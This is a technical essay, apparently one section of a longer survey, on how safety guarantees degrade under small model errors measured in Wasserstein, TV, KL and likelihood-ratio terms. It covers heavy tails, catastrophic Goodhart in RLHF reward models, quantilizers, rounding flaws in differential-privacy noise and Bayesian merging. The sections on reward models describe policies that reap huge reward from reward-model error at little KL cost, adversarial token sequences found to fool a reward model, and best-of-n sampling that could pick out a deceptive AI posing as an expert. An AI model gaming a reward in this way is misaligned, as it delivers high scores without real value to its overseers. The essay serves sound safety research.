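Kara and Yüksel list conditions under which learning from samples works. It works if the sensor is continuous in TV, the costs are bounded and continuous, and the action set is compact. With other sensors, the designer can restrict the policies so that sample averages of the resulting costs converge to the true averages uniformly over all permitted policies. Statisticians call a class of functions with this property a Glivenko–Cantelli class. The property holds, for example, if the expected cost, as a function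 of the state, has the same bounds on its size and slope for every permitted policy. This restriction excludes the policy that looks for exact matches, and the learned policy's real cost then converges to the best that the permitted policies can achieve.

Another option is to estimate a density instead of using the raw samples. Kara and Yüksel mention that if the source is known to have a density, some estimators converge to it in TV. The TV bounds then apply for any sensor. But if a controller fills a tank exactly to the brim, the distribution of the tank's level has no density at that point.

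Learned models converge in Wasserstein distance under mild conditions but may fail to converge in TV, so Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, work directly with $W_1$. For a class of systems they call Wasserstein regular, they bound the loss from running a policy optimised for an approximate model in terms of the $W_1$ distance between the approximate and the true dynamics, for both discounted and long-run average costs. From this they derive how many samples a designer needs to learn the distribution of the disturbances acting on a system.

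## Which guarantees survive a small Wasserstein error but fail under a small total variation or KL error?

A guarantee can be continuous in $W_1$ but not in TV or KL only if outcomes can lie arbitrarily far apart. One example is a guarantee on expected damage when damage has no upper limit. Let the outcome $x\ge 0$ be a loss in dollars, and let the damage be $h(x)=x$.

$W_1$ suits this harm functional almost perfectly. The reason is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the theorem behind the test-function formula for $W_1$. The half of the theorem that matters for safety has a short proof. Pair the outcomes $x$ of $P$ with outcomes $y$ of $Q$ so that their average distance is $W_1$. If damage changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the damages in each pair differ by at most $L\,d(x,y)$, and averaging over the pairs gives

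$$|\mathbb{E}_P[h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h]|\le L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

For losses in dollars, the Lipschitz constant is $L=1$, so a $W_1$ error of one dollar changes the expected loss by at most one dollar, however large a single loss can get.

A small TV error does not by itself bound the change in expected loss. Let $P$ put all its probability on a loss of 0, and let $Q$ move probability $\varepsilon$ to a loss of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The TV distance is $\varepsilon$, but the expected loss under $Q$ is $\varepsilon\cdot 1/\varepsilon^2=1/\varepsilon$. This is 1,000 dollars for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a million dollars for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, and it grows without limit as the TV distance goes to 0.

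If the damage $h$ has no upper limit, the guarantee is discontinuous in TV at every distribution $P$ with finite expected damage, not just at the point mass at 0. For every $n$, some outcome does damage of at least $n^2$. Mixing $P$ with a $1/n$ chance of that outcome produces a TV error of at most $1/n$ and an expected damage of at least $n$. If $h$ is bounded, the guarantee is continuous in TV, because the expected damage changes by at most the range of $h$ times the TV error.

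A small $W_1$ error doesn't guarantee a small error in expected damage if the damage is the square of the loss. Moving a probability $n^{-3}$ to the loss $n^2$ is a Wasserstein error of only $1/n$, yet it adds $n$ to the expected damage. The stricter distance $W_2$, which averages squared distances, handles this case. A small $W_1$ error is also hard to confirm from data, because it limits how much probability the model can miss on rare, enormous losses. A team that claims an error below one dollar is also claiming that its model isn't missing a one-in-a-million chance of an extra loss of two million dollars. Ten thousand observations would contain such a loss only about 1% of the time.

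### Heavy tails and KL divergence

In the point-mass example, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ is infinite because $P$ assigns zero probability to positive losses. A counterexample to continuity in this KL needs a $P$ that assigns positive probability to arbitrarily large losses, such as a power law. Let $P(X>t)=t^{-2}$ for $t\ge1$, so that the mean loss is 2 and a loss above 1,000,000 has probability $10^{-12}$.

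Now let $Q$ raise that probability to 0.001 and keep the shape of the distribution on each side of 1,000,000. The likelihood ratio is constant on each side, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx0.0207-0.0010\approx0.020$$

nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Under this power law, losses above $t$ average $2t$. The enlarged tail therefore contributes $0.001\times2{,}000{,}000=2{,}000$ to the mean, which rises from 2 to about 2,002.

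The same construction works with other thresholds. Each case in the table raises the probability of a loss above its threshold $t$ to $1/\sqrt t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability of exceeding $t$ under $P$ | Under $Q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ | Mean loss under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 202 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 0.020 | 2,002 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 20,002 |
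| $10^{10}$ | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00001 | 0.00034 | 200,002 |

The KL divergence goes to zero while the mean goes to infinity. To see which distributions permit this, compare what the change costs with what it adds. Raising the probability of losses above $t$ to $p$ costs roughly $p\ln\big(p/P(X>t)\big)$ nats and adds at least about $pt$ to the mean. With $p=1/t$ the addition is at least about one dollar for any tail, and only the cost varies:

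| Tail $P(X>t)$ | Cost in nats at $t=100$ | Cost in nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-2}$ | 0.036 | 0.000013 |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}$ | 0.044 | 0.0010 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| $e^{-t^2/2}$ | 50 | 500,000 |

The exponential tail is the borderline case. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that $e^{st}P(X>t)$ tends to infinity for every $s>0$. For such distributions, the KL divergence needed to raise the mean by one dollar by moving probability beyond $t$ tends to zero as $t$ grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but so is $e^{-\sqrt t}$, which shrinks faster than any power law.

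For some of these distributions, even an arbitrarily small KL error allows an infinite mean. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows this for lognormal, power-law and heavy-tailed Weibull models of financial losses. For example, let $P$ be lognormal (the logarithm of the loss is Gaussian), and let $R$ have density $1/x^2$ for $x\ge1$, which gives it an infinite mean. $\mathrm{KL}(R\Vert P)$ is finite because the logarithm of a lognormal density falls only like $(\ln x)^2$, which has a finite average under $R$. The mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R$ is then within $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(R\Vert P)$ of $P$ in KL divergence, and its mean is infinite for every positive $\varepsilon$.

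### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

With light tails, KL does control expected damage. The tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for every function $f$ with a finite average $\mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{f}].$$

To prove the inequality, we start with the fact that the average of $e^f$ under $P$ is at least the average under $Q$ of $e^f$ times the ratio $P/Q$, because outcomes that $Q$ rules out can only add to the average under $P$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, and the logarithm of the ratio averages to $-\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ under $Q$. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) includes the full statement, in which $f=\ln(Q/P)$ gives equality, so the inequality can't be improved in general.

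Write $\mu$ for the expected damage under $P$ and apply the inequality to $f=s(h-\mu)$, with a number $s>0$ that we are free to choose:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mu\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\psi(s)}{s},\qquad\psi(s)=\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{s(h-\mu)}\big].$$

If the damage has a light tail under $P$, then for small $s$, $\psi(s)$ is finite and approximately $\sigma^2s^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Given a tolerance, we pick $s$ small enough that $\psi(s)/s$ is less than half of it. A small enough KL divergence then keeps the other term within the remaining half. Damage can't go below zero, so the same argument applied to $-h$ rules out a large fall. If the tail is heavy, $\psi(s)$ is infinite for every $s>0$, and so is the bound.

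For Gaussian damage (ignoring that it can go negative) the best choice of $s$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mu\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)}.$$

The KL error of 0.020 nats that raised the power law's mean from 2 to 2,002 can raise a Gaussian mean by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the mean of an exponential distribution from 1 to at most 1.21. For small errors, both bounds grow with the square root of the KL error, as in Pinsker's inequality. The square root has infinite slope at zero, so these means are continuous in the KL error there but not Lipschitz.

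The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters. The bound limits harm under $Q$ using $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, and it needs the loss to have a light tail under $P$. With a model error, $Q$ is the world and $P$ is the learned model, and maximum likelihood minimises this divergence. With an implementation error, $Q$ is a deployed system trained to imitate an ideal $P$, and maximum likelihood controls $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$ instead. That divergence grows by only about $\varepsilon$ when $Q$ puts probability $\varepsilon$ on a huge loss, so light tails under $P$ don't help.

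### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this contrast to reward models. A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original language model. The penalty is meant to limit the effect of the reward model's errors. The reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a text and $X$ is the reward model's error.

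Their theorem on heavy tails is the general form of the power-law example. Given a heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some distribution has a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$ from the reference. The proof raises the probability of values above $t$ to $c/t$ and lets $t$ grow. The contrasting theorem covers light-tailed references: a bounded KL divergence keeps the mean bounded, and the mean returns to its reference value as the divergence goes to zero. (Donsker–Varadhan gives this directly.)

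These statements are about distributions of numbers, but a language model produces texts. Kwa and colleagues extend them to texts by multiplying the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward. The divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of texts then equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. Since a language model writes one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, some policy produces exactly the reweighted distribution.

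Suppose the true value $V$ has a light tail but the error $X$ gives the reward a heavy one. Then there is a sequence of policies whose KL divergence from the original model tends to zero and whose expected reward tends to infinity, but whose expected true value ends up no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

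The damage is a little less severe than the name suggests. True value is light-tailed here, so it is continuous in KL, and these policies end up about as good as the original model. But a high reward at low KL doesn't mean the policy is good. Heavy-tailed damage is worse for a safety guarantee. If the harm done by the original model's outputs has a heavy tail, the same theorem yields policies with almost no KL divergence from that model and arbitrarily large expected harm.

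It is easy to build a policy whose average score grows without limit while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays bounded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe a selector that usually picks one of $n$ samples at random but, with probability $c/\ln n$, picks the highest-scoring one. Always picking the highest-scoring sample gives a KL divergence of at most $\ln n$ nats from random selection, so picking it with probability $c/\ln n$ gives at most $c$ nats. If scores exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt t}$, the selector's average score still grows at least in proportion to $\ln n$.

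It is less clear whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, reward and divergence will more likely both grow large, so true value could grow too. With a cap on KL, which some training set-ups approximate by adjusting the penalty, they expect true value to gain little. They argue this from a toy model in which making a rare exploit more extreme raises reward more than improving ordinary answers does.

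Kwa and colleagues also claim that if $X$ and $V$ both have light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit. The proof in their appendix assumes its conclusion in the last step, so it doesn't establish the result. A direct argument works if $X$ and $V$ are independent and their tails shrink faster than every exponential. With a penalty weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}=e^{X/\beta}e^{V/\beta}$, so it favors high values of $V$ exponentially, and more strongly as $\beta$ shrinks.

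Independence is doing real work there. In a counterexample from the same paper, $V$ is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The highest rewards then come almost entirely from errors, and the expected $V$ among texts with very high reward tends to 1 instead of infinity. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among large errors the reward still favours the top of the interval.)

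Other work on Goodhart's law supports this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether optimising the measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and includes an example in which a lighter-tailed gap makes the true goal fall faster. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find that even with Gaussian rewards, best-of-N sampling can select wrong answers over correct ones despite their lower mean score, if the variance of their scores is large enough.

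### Are the tails of reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of how slowly a tail decays. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

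Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that outputs it 1% of the time would be about 13.4 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. For the same 13.4 nats, a policy could output only the highest-scoring 1.6 millionths of Llama's ordinary texts. If rewards are normal, those texts score nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

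More recent measurements mostly agree. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) treats reward scores as roughly normal and reports empirical support. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) shows the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2's scores for 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail was close to Gaussian. However, the theorem is about the far tail, and 5,000 samples reveal little about events much rarer than one in a thousand.

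Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of four language models' completions on 30,000 prompts each. The estimated tail index was between 0.9 and 1.2, where 0 means an exponential tail and 1 or more means an infinite mean. But the toxicity scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the heavy tail was an artefact of fitting an unbounded tail to bounded scores. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the index for the top 1% fell to between −0.18 and 0, which is light. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use "heavy" in a different sense. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum, so their results don't bear on this question.

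The main counter-evidence comes from deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small model, under a KL penalty, to find token sequences that fool a Skywork reward model. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model first rose and then fell. A penalty based on the Rényi divergence of order 2 or 4, which penalises large likelihood ratios more heavily, made the tail lighter and prevented the fall. The theorem concerns the tail under the original policy, whereas this experiment measured it under a policy trained to exploit the reward model, but the experiment does show that ordinary sampling can miss very high rewards that optimisation finds.

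All of these numbers describe scores given to texts. A safety guarantee depends on the tail of the damage that an agent's actions do in the world, which none of these numbers measure.

### Harm with a very large upper limit

Real harm is arguably always bounded, since there is only so much money to lose and only so many people to hurt. Kwa and colleagues concede that a language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

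The objection is correct about continuity, but the guarantee still fails in practice. If an accident could kill at most eight billion people, the expected number of deaths has a Lipschitz constant of up to eight billion in TV. A TV error of 0.001 could then add up to eight million expected deaths. Guaranteeing a change of less than one expected death would require a TV error below $1.25\times10^{-10}$.

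KL behaves in much the same way. Capping the losses in the power-law example at ten million only lowers the mean under $Q$ from 2,002 to about 1,902. More generally, if losses are capped at $M$, raising the probability of reaching the cap from $1/M^2$ to $1/M$ adds about one dollar to the expected loss and produces a KL divergence of about $(\ln M-1)/M$ nats. That is $1.5\times10^{-6}$ nats for a cap of ten million and $2.7\times10^{-9}$ for a cap of eight billion. For Gaussian damage with a standard deviation of one dollar, raising the expected loss by one dollar requires a KL divergence of half a nat.

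A lower cap would give a better constant, but Kruse and colleagues note that the level at which one truncates a heavy-tailed model "always remains somewhat arbitrary". The cap also changes what the guarantee covers, because any loss above it counts only as much as the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped profits has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

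## Why do likelihood-ratio bounds fail when a model is slightly wrong about what is possible?

A likelihood-ratio bound avoids the problem of heavy tails. If no event is more than $C$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$, the expected damage under $P$ is at most $C$ times the expected damage under $Q$, even if damage has no upper limit. But the bound requires absolute continuity, meaning that any event with probability zero under $Q$ must also have probability zero under $P$. Seemingly negligible errors in learned models, computer rounding and Bayesian forecasts can break this condition.

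### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around such a bound. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes the problem she wanted to solve. A utility function rarely covers everything its designers care about, and an agent that maximises it may do great damage to whatever the function leaves out. For instance, an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

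A $q$-quantilizer starts from a base policy $B$, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their total probability under $B$ reaches $q$. If the last action would push the total past $q$, only part of its probability counts. The quantilizer then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each. With 1,000 actions that are equally likely under $B$ and $q=0.01$, it picks one of the ten best, each with probability 1/10.

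Let $S(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. This is $B(a)/q$ for actions above the cut-off, at most that for the action on the cut-off, and zero for the rest, so $S(a)\le B(a)/q$ for every action. Now let $c(a)\ge0$ be the cost of each action in terms of whatever the utility function leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_S[c]=\sum_a S(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a B(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_B[c]}{q}.$$

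A 0.01-quantilizer therefore has at most 100 times the expected cost of its base policy. This bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know the cost function.

No policy with this guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Suppose that a policy $S$ has an expected cost at most $1/q$ times that of $B$ for every non-negative cost function. For the function that equals 1 on a single action $a$ and 0 on the others, this condition becomes $S(a)\le B(a)/q$, so every policy with the guarantee has the same cap on each action. The quantilizer gets the most utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

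The assumption that costs are never negative is stronger than it looks, because it rules out hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's theorem to actions that can do unmeasured good as well as unmeasured harm. If the hidden benefit of an action is at most $b$ and the base policy's average hidden loss is at most $k$, then the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

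$$\frac kq+\frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

For $q=0.01$ and $k=10^{-6}$, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 raises this limit from 0.0001 to about 99. The new limit is tight. If 99% of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the remaining 1% have a hidden loss of about 99, the base policy almost breaks even. But if that 1% ranks highest on the utility function, the quantilizer chooses only those actions. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, no guarantee holds for any $q$ below 1.

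Carey also proves that if a policy gives any probability to an action the base policy never takes, the policy's worst-case loss is unlimited, because that action's hidden loss can be arbitrarily large without affecting the base policy's average. This rules out many obvious ways to combine imitation with optimisation. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the base policy typically gives each exact action probability zero. Any method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations then has no guarantee.

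### A learned base policy

Taylor's theorem compares the quantilizer with the base policy $B$ that it uses. The theorem always holds, but a safety case must compare the quantilizer with the trusted policy $T$. According to the essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, nobody knows how to write down such a policy explicitly. The natural substitute is a generative model trained on what people do. MIRI also warns in its summary that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

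Let the learned base policy have TV error $e$, so that $\mathrm{TV}(B,T)=e$, and let costs lie between 0 and 1. The expected cost of $B$ is then at most $e$ higher than that of $T$, and the quantilizer multiplies the result by at most $1/q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_S[c]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[c]+e}{q}.$$

Suppose the trusted policy causes a catastrophe with probability $10^{-6}$ and $q=0.01$. With a perfect base policy, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-4}$. A TV error of 0.001 in the base policy raises the bound to about 0.1.

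| TV error $e$ of the base policy | Bound on the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe | Largest possible ratio to the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0001001 | infinite |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0002 | infinite |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.1001 | infinite |
| $10^{-2}$ | 1 (no constraint) | infinite |

Suppose the learned model moves probability 0.001 to a harmful action that the trusted policy never takes. In the worst case, that action has the highest expected utility. It then makes up a tenth of the top 1% of actions, so the quantilizer picks it a tenth of the time. If the model moves probability 0.01 or more to such actions, the quantilizer may pick only those actions.

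The bound in the middle column is continuous, with a large constant. The quantilizer itself is continuous in the same way: two quantilizers that use the same ranking, one built on $B$ and the other on $T$, differ in TV by at most $e/q$. To prove this, suppose that the cut-off for $B$ is higher than the cut-off for $T$. Any action that the first quantilizer picks more often than the second then lies at or above the higher cut-off, where the gap in probability is at most $(B(a)-T(a))/q$. These gaps add up to at most $e/q$. If the cut-off for $T$ is higher, the same argument works with the roles swapped. (The argument also covers equal cut-offs if one starts from the quantilizer that gives the cut-off action less probability.)

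By contrast, any positive error can make the ratio in the last column infinite. If $B(a)>0$ and $T(a)=0$ for an action above the cut-off, no constant $C$ satisfies $S(a)\le C\cdot T(a)$, however small $B(a)$ is. The opposite error, where the model leaves out something that the trusted policy does, is harmless here because the quantilizer never does it. The designer needs a bound of the form $B(a)\le C\cdot T(a)$, which gives $S(a)\le(C/q)\,T(a)$. Maximum likelihood doesn't ensure this bound, because it barely penalises a model for allowing something impossible.

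Losing the ratio bound matters most when costs can be large. If the worst possible cost is $M$ instead of 1, the bound becomes $(\mathbb{E}_T[c]+Me)/q$. For an accident that could kill eight billion people, with $e=10^{-9}$ and $q=0.01$, the bound allows up to 800 expected deaths even if the trusted policy never kills anyone, whereas the original theorem would have guaranteed zero.

Assuming that the trusted policy takes every action with at least some tiny probability doesn't help much. If that probability is $10^{-12}$ for some action and the model raises it to $10^{-6}$, the TV error can still be about one in a million, but the quantilizer can take the action $10^8$ times as often as the trusted policy. The designer can't easily detect such an error, because an action that never appears in three million demonstrations could have probability zero under the trusted policy, or any probability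 up to about one in a million.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same concern, without the arithmetic, about a simple approximation to a quantilizer that samples several answers from a language model and returns the best one. It argues that as the number of samples grows, the returned answer becomes less likely under the original distribution, and therefore more likely to come from something that a collection of good people's plans would never contain, such as a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. This procedure has a ratio bound too. Returning the best of $n$ samples makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, because an answer must be sampled to be returned. But if one answer in a thousand comes from such a source and always scores highest, the best of 100 samples will come from that source about 9.5% of the time.

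Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop and playing video pinball. The agents saw a flawed reward, and Carey scored them on the true one. The pure optimisers exploited the flaws and did badly on all three tasks, while the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping (with $q=0.01$) and did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that the theorem didn't strictly cover these agents, because they had only samples from the base distribution and their training only approximated the quantilizer.

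### Rounding errors in privacy software

Even a model that isn't learned from data can be wrong about what is possible. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that ordinary rounding broke a proven ratio bound in all four general-purpose privacy systems then publicly available.

Differential privacy is a likelihood-ratio bound on what a database reveals about any one person. A system answers questions about the database with some random noise added. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ only in one person's records. The system is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $A$ of answers,

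$$\Pr[\text{answer from }D\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{answer from }D'\in A].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, no answer is more than about 1% more likely with one database than with the other, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether a given person is in the database.

The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|x|/\lambda}$. If one person can change the true answer by at most 1, then changing that person's data shifts the distribution of noisy answers by at most 1. The ratio of the original and shifted densities is at most $e^{1/\lambda}$ everywhere, which gives $\varepsilon=1/\lambda$, so more noise gives more privacy. This proof is correct for real numbers.

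Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and uneven gaps between them. The usual way to generate Laplace noise is to take the logarithm of a random number and multiply it by $\lambda$. After rounding, some floating-point values come up several times as often as they should and others never come up. Because the noise is added to a different true answer for each database, the missing outputs also differ. Some outputs are therefore possible with one database and impossible with the other, which makes their likelihood ratio infinite.

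Mironov gives a simpler example of the same effect. Suppose a system reports how many people in a database have some property, and the noise it adds to the count is always an even number. Then the reported number is even exactly when the true count is even. If two databases have counts that differ by 1, a single answer is enough to tell them apart, even if the noise is in the millions.

Adding more noise didn't help in the actual systems either. Mironov measured how often a single output was impossible under the neighbouring database, and found that this happened at least 35% of the time for noise scales $\lambda$ up to 3. For $\lambda=10^6$ the theorem allows the probabilities to differ by only one part in a million, yet almost 40% of outputs revealed which database they came from. Rounding at that scale shifts outputs by only around a ten-billionth of a unit, which is a tiny error in Wasserstein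 distance. In a demonstration on one of the systems, Mironov recovered an entire database of 18,000 records, although the system calculated a total privacy loss below $10^{-6}$.

Rounding the noise to a coarser grid before adding it doesn't fix the problem, because two true answers that differ by half a grid step then have no outputs in common. Filling in the missing noise values doesn't fix it either, because the addition itself rounds differently for different true answers.

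What does work is to round after adding the noise. Mironov's "snapping mechanism" rounds the final answer to a grid with steps of roughly $\lambda$, so the possible outputs are the same for every database. Each grid point corresponds to a whole interval of unrounded answers, and floating-point errors change the probability of such an interval only by a factor very close to 1. The mechanism provably satisfies the ratio bound with

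$$\varepsilon=\frac1\lambda\left(1+2^{-49}K\right),$$

where $K$ is a limit on the size of the answers, larger than $\lambda$ but less than $2^{46}\lambda$. For $K$ equal to a million, $\varepsilon$ grows by about two parts in a billion. Once the zeros agree, then, the guarantee is nearly as good as the ideal one.

Gaussian noise, the usual choice for training neural networks privately, has the same weakness. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) showed that common Gaussian noise generators, including those in NumPy and PyTorch, produce values that rule out one of two neighbouring databases. In private training, an observer could tell whether a batch contained a particular record with up to about 93% success. The standard guarantee for Gaussian noise lets the ratio bound fail with a small probability $\delta$. This allowance would cover outputs that are impossible under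 one database if they were rare, but these outputs were too common for it to cover.

Noise generators that work only with whole numbers avoid the rounding problem. Jin and colleagues found that two implementations still leaked information because larger noise took longer to generate. The proof covered only the distribution of answers, but an observer could also see how long each answer took. A model can therefore be wrong about what is possible because it leaves out part of what happens.

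### Bayesian forecasts and the merging of opinions

The same kind of ratio bound underlies many guarantees about learning. A Bayesian forecaster considers several hypotheses about the world, gives each a prior weight, and predicts with the weighted average. Suppose that the true distribution $P^*$ is one of the hypotheses and has weight $w$. The forecaster's overall distribution is then a mixture $M=wP^*+(1-w)R$, where $R$ averages the other hypotheses. Since $R$ can't contribute a negative probability, $M(A)\ge wP^*(A)$, and so

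$$P^*(A)\le\frac{M(A)}{w}\quad\text{for every event }A.$$

If the true distribution has weight 0.001 in the mixture, and the mixture gives catastrophe a probability of $10^{-9}$, the true probability of catastrophe is at most $10^{-6}$. The bound also holds for events that depend on an infinite sequence of observations.

It follows that $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\Vert M)\le\ln(1/w)$ over the whole sequence. The KL divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the expected divergences between their predictions at each step, so this bound limits the forecaster's total expected error. For $w=0.001$ the limit is 6.9 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a one-step prediction whose TV error exceeds 0.1 adds at least 0.02 nats, so the expected number of such errors is at most 345, however long the forecaster runs.

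In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved a stronger result, known as the merging of opinions theorem. If the truth $P^*$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the forecaster's distribution $M$, then, with probability 1 under $P^*$, the TV distance between the predictions of $P^*$ and $M$ for the entire future tends to zero as observations accumulate. The condition holds whenever $M$ gives positive weight to $P^*$.

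QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, from a series of open lectures on quantitative economics, includes a full proof. Let $Z_n$ be the ratio of $P^*$'s probability for the first $n$ observations to $M$'s probability for them. Under $M$, the expected value of the next ratio always equals the current one. A non-negative sequence with this property (a martingale) converges, so $Z_n$ tends to some limit $Z$, which is the likelihood ratio for the whole infinite sequence. Under $P^*$, the limit is positive with probability 1. After $n$ observations, the likelihood ratio for the remaining future is $Z/Z_n$, which tends to 1. The TV distance between the two predictions of the future is

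$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\,|Z-Z_n|\;\big|\;\text{first }n\text{ observations}\big]}{2Z_n},$$

and the rest of the proof shows that this tends to zero. If the truth has weight $w$, no ratio exceeds $1/w$, and this last step is easier.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon simulates two forecasters who watch the same coin. One initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, but neither rules out any bias between 0 and 1. In 80 runs, with the true bias drawn from the first forecaster's prior, the average TV distance between their predictions of the future was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000.

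These forecasters' predictions merge with each other but not with the true distribution. Each forecaster spreads its prior over a continuum of possible biases, which gives the exact true bias zero weight. QuantEcon shows that the TV distance between either forecaster's prediction of all future tosses and the true distribution stays at 1 forever, even though the prediction for the next toss converges to the right probability.

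### A coin with a bias of 0.501

A tiny error about one coin toss can grow into complete disagreement about all future tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.501 and a model assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair. The KL divergence of the truth from the model is about $2\times10^{-6}$ nats per toss, and the TV distance for one toss is 0.001.

| Tosses | KL divergence in nats | TV | Largest ratio of true to model probability |
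|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 480 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.68 | about $10^{868}$ |
| 10,000,000 | 20 | 0.998 | about $10^{8677}$ |
| infinitely many | infinite | 1 | infinite |

The likelihood ratio is largest when every toss is heads, and it grows by a factor of 1.002 with each toss. After 10,000 tosses, the two distributions are still hard to tell apart, but the bound on their ratio is too large to be useful.

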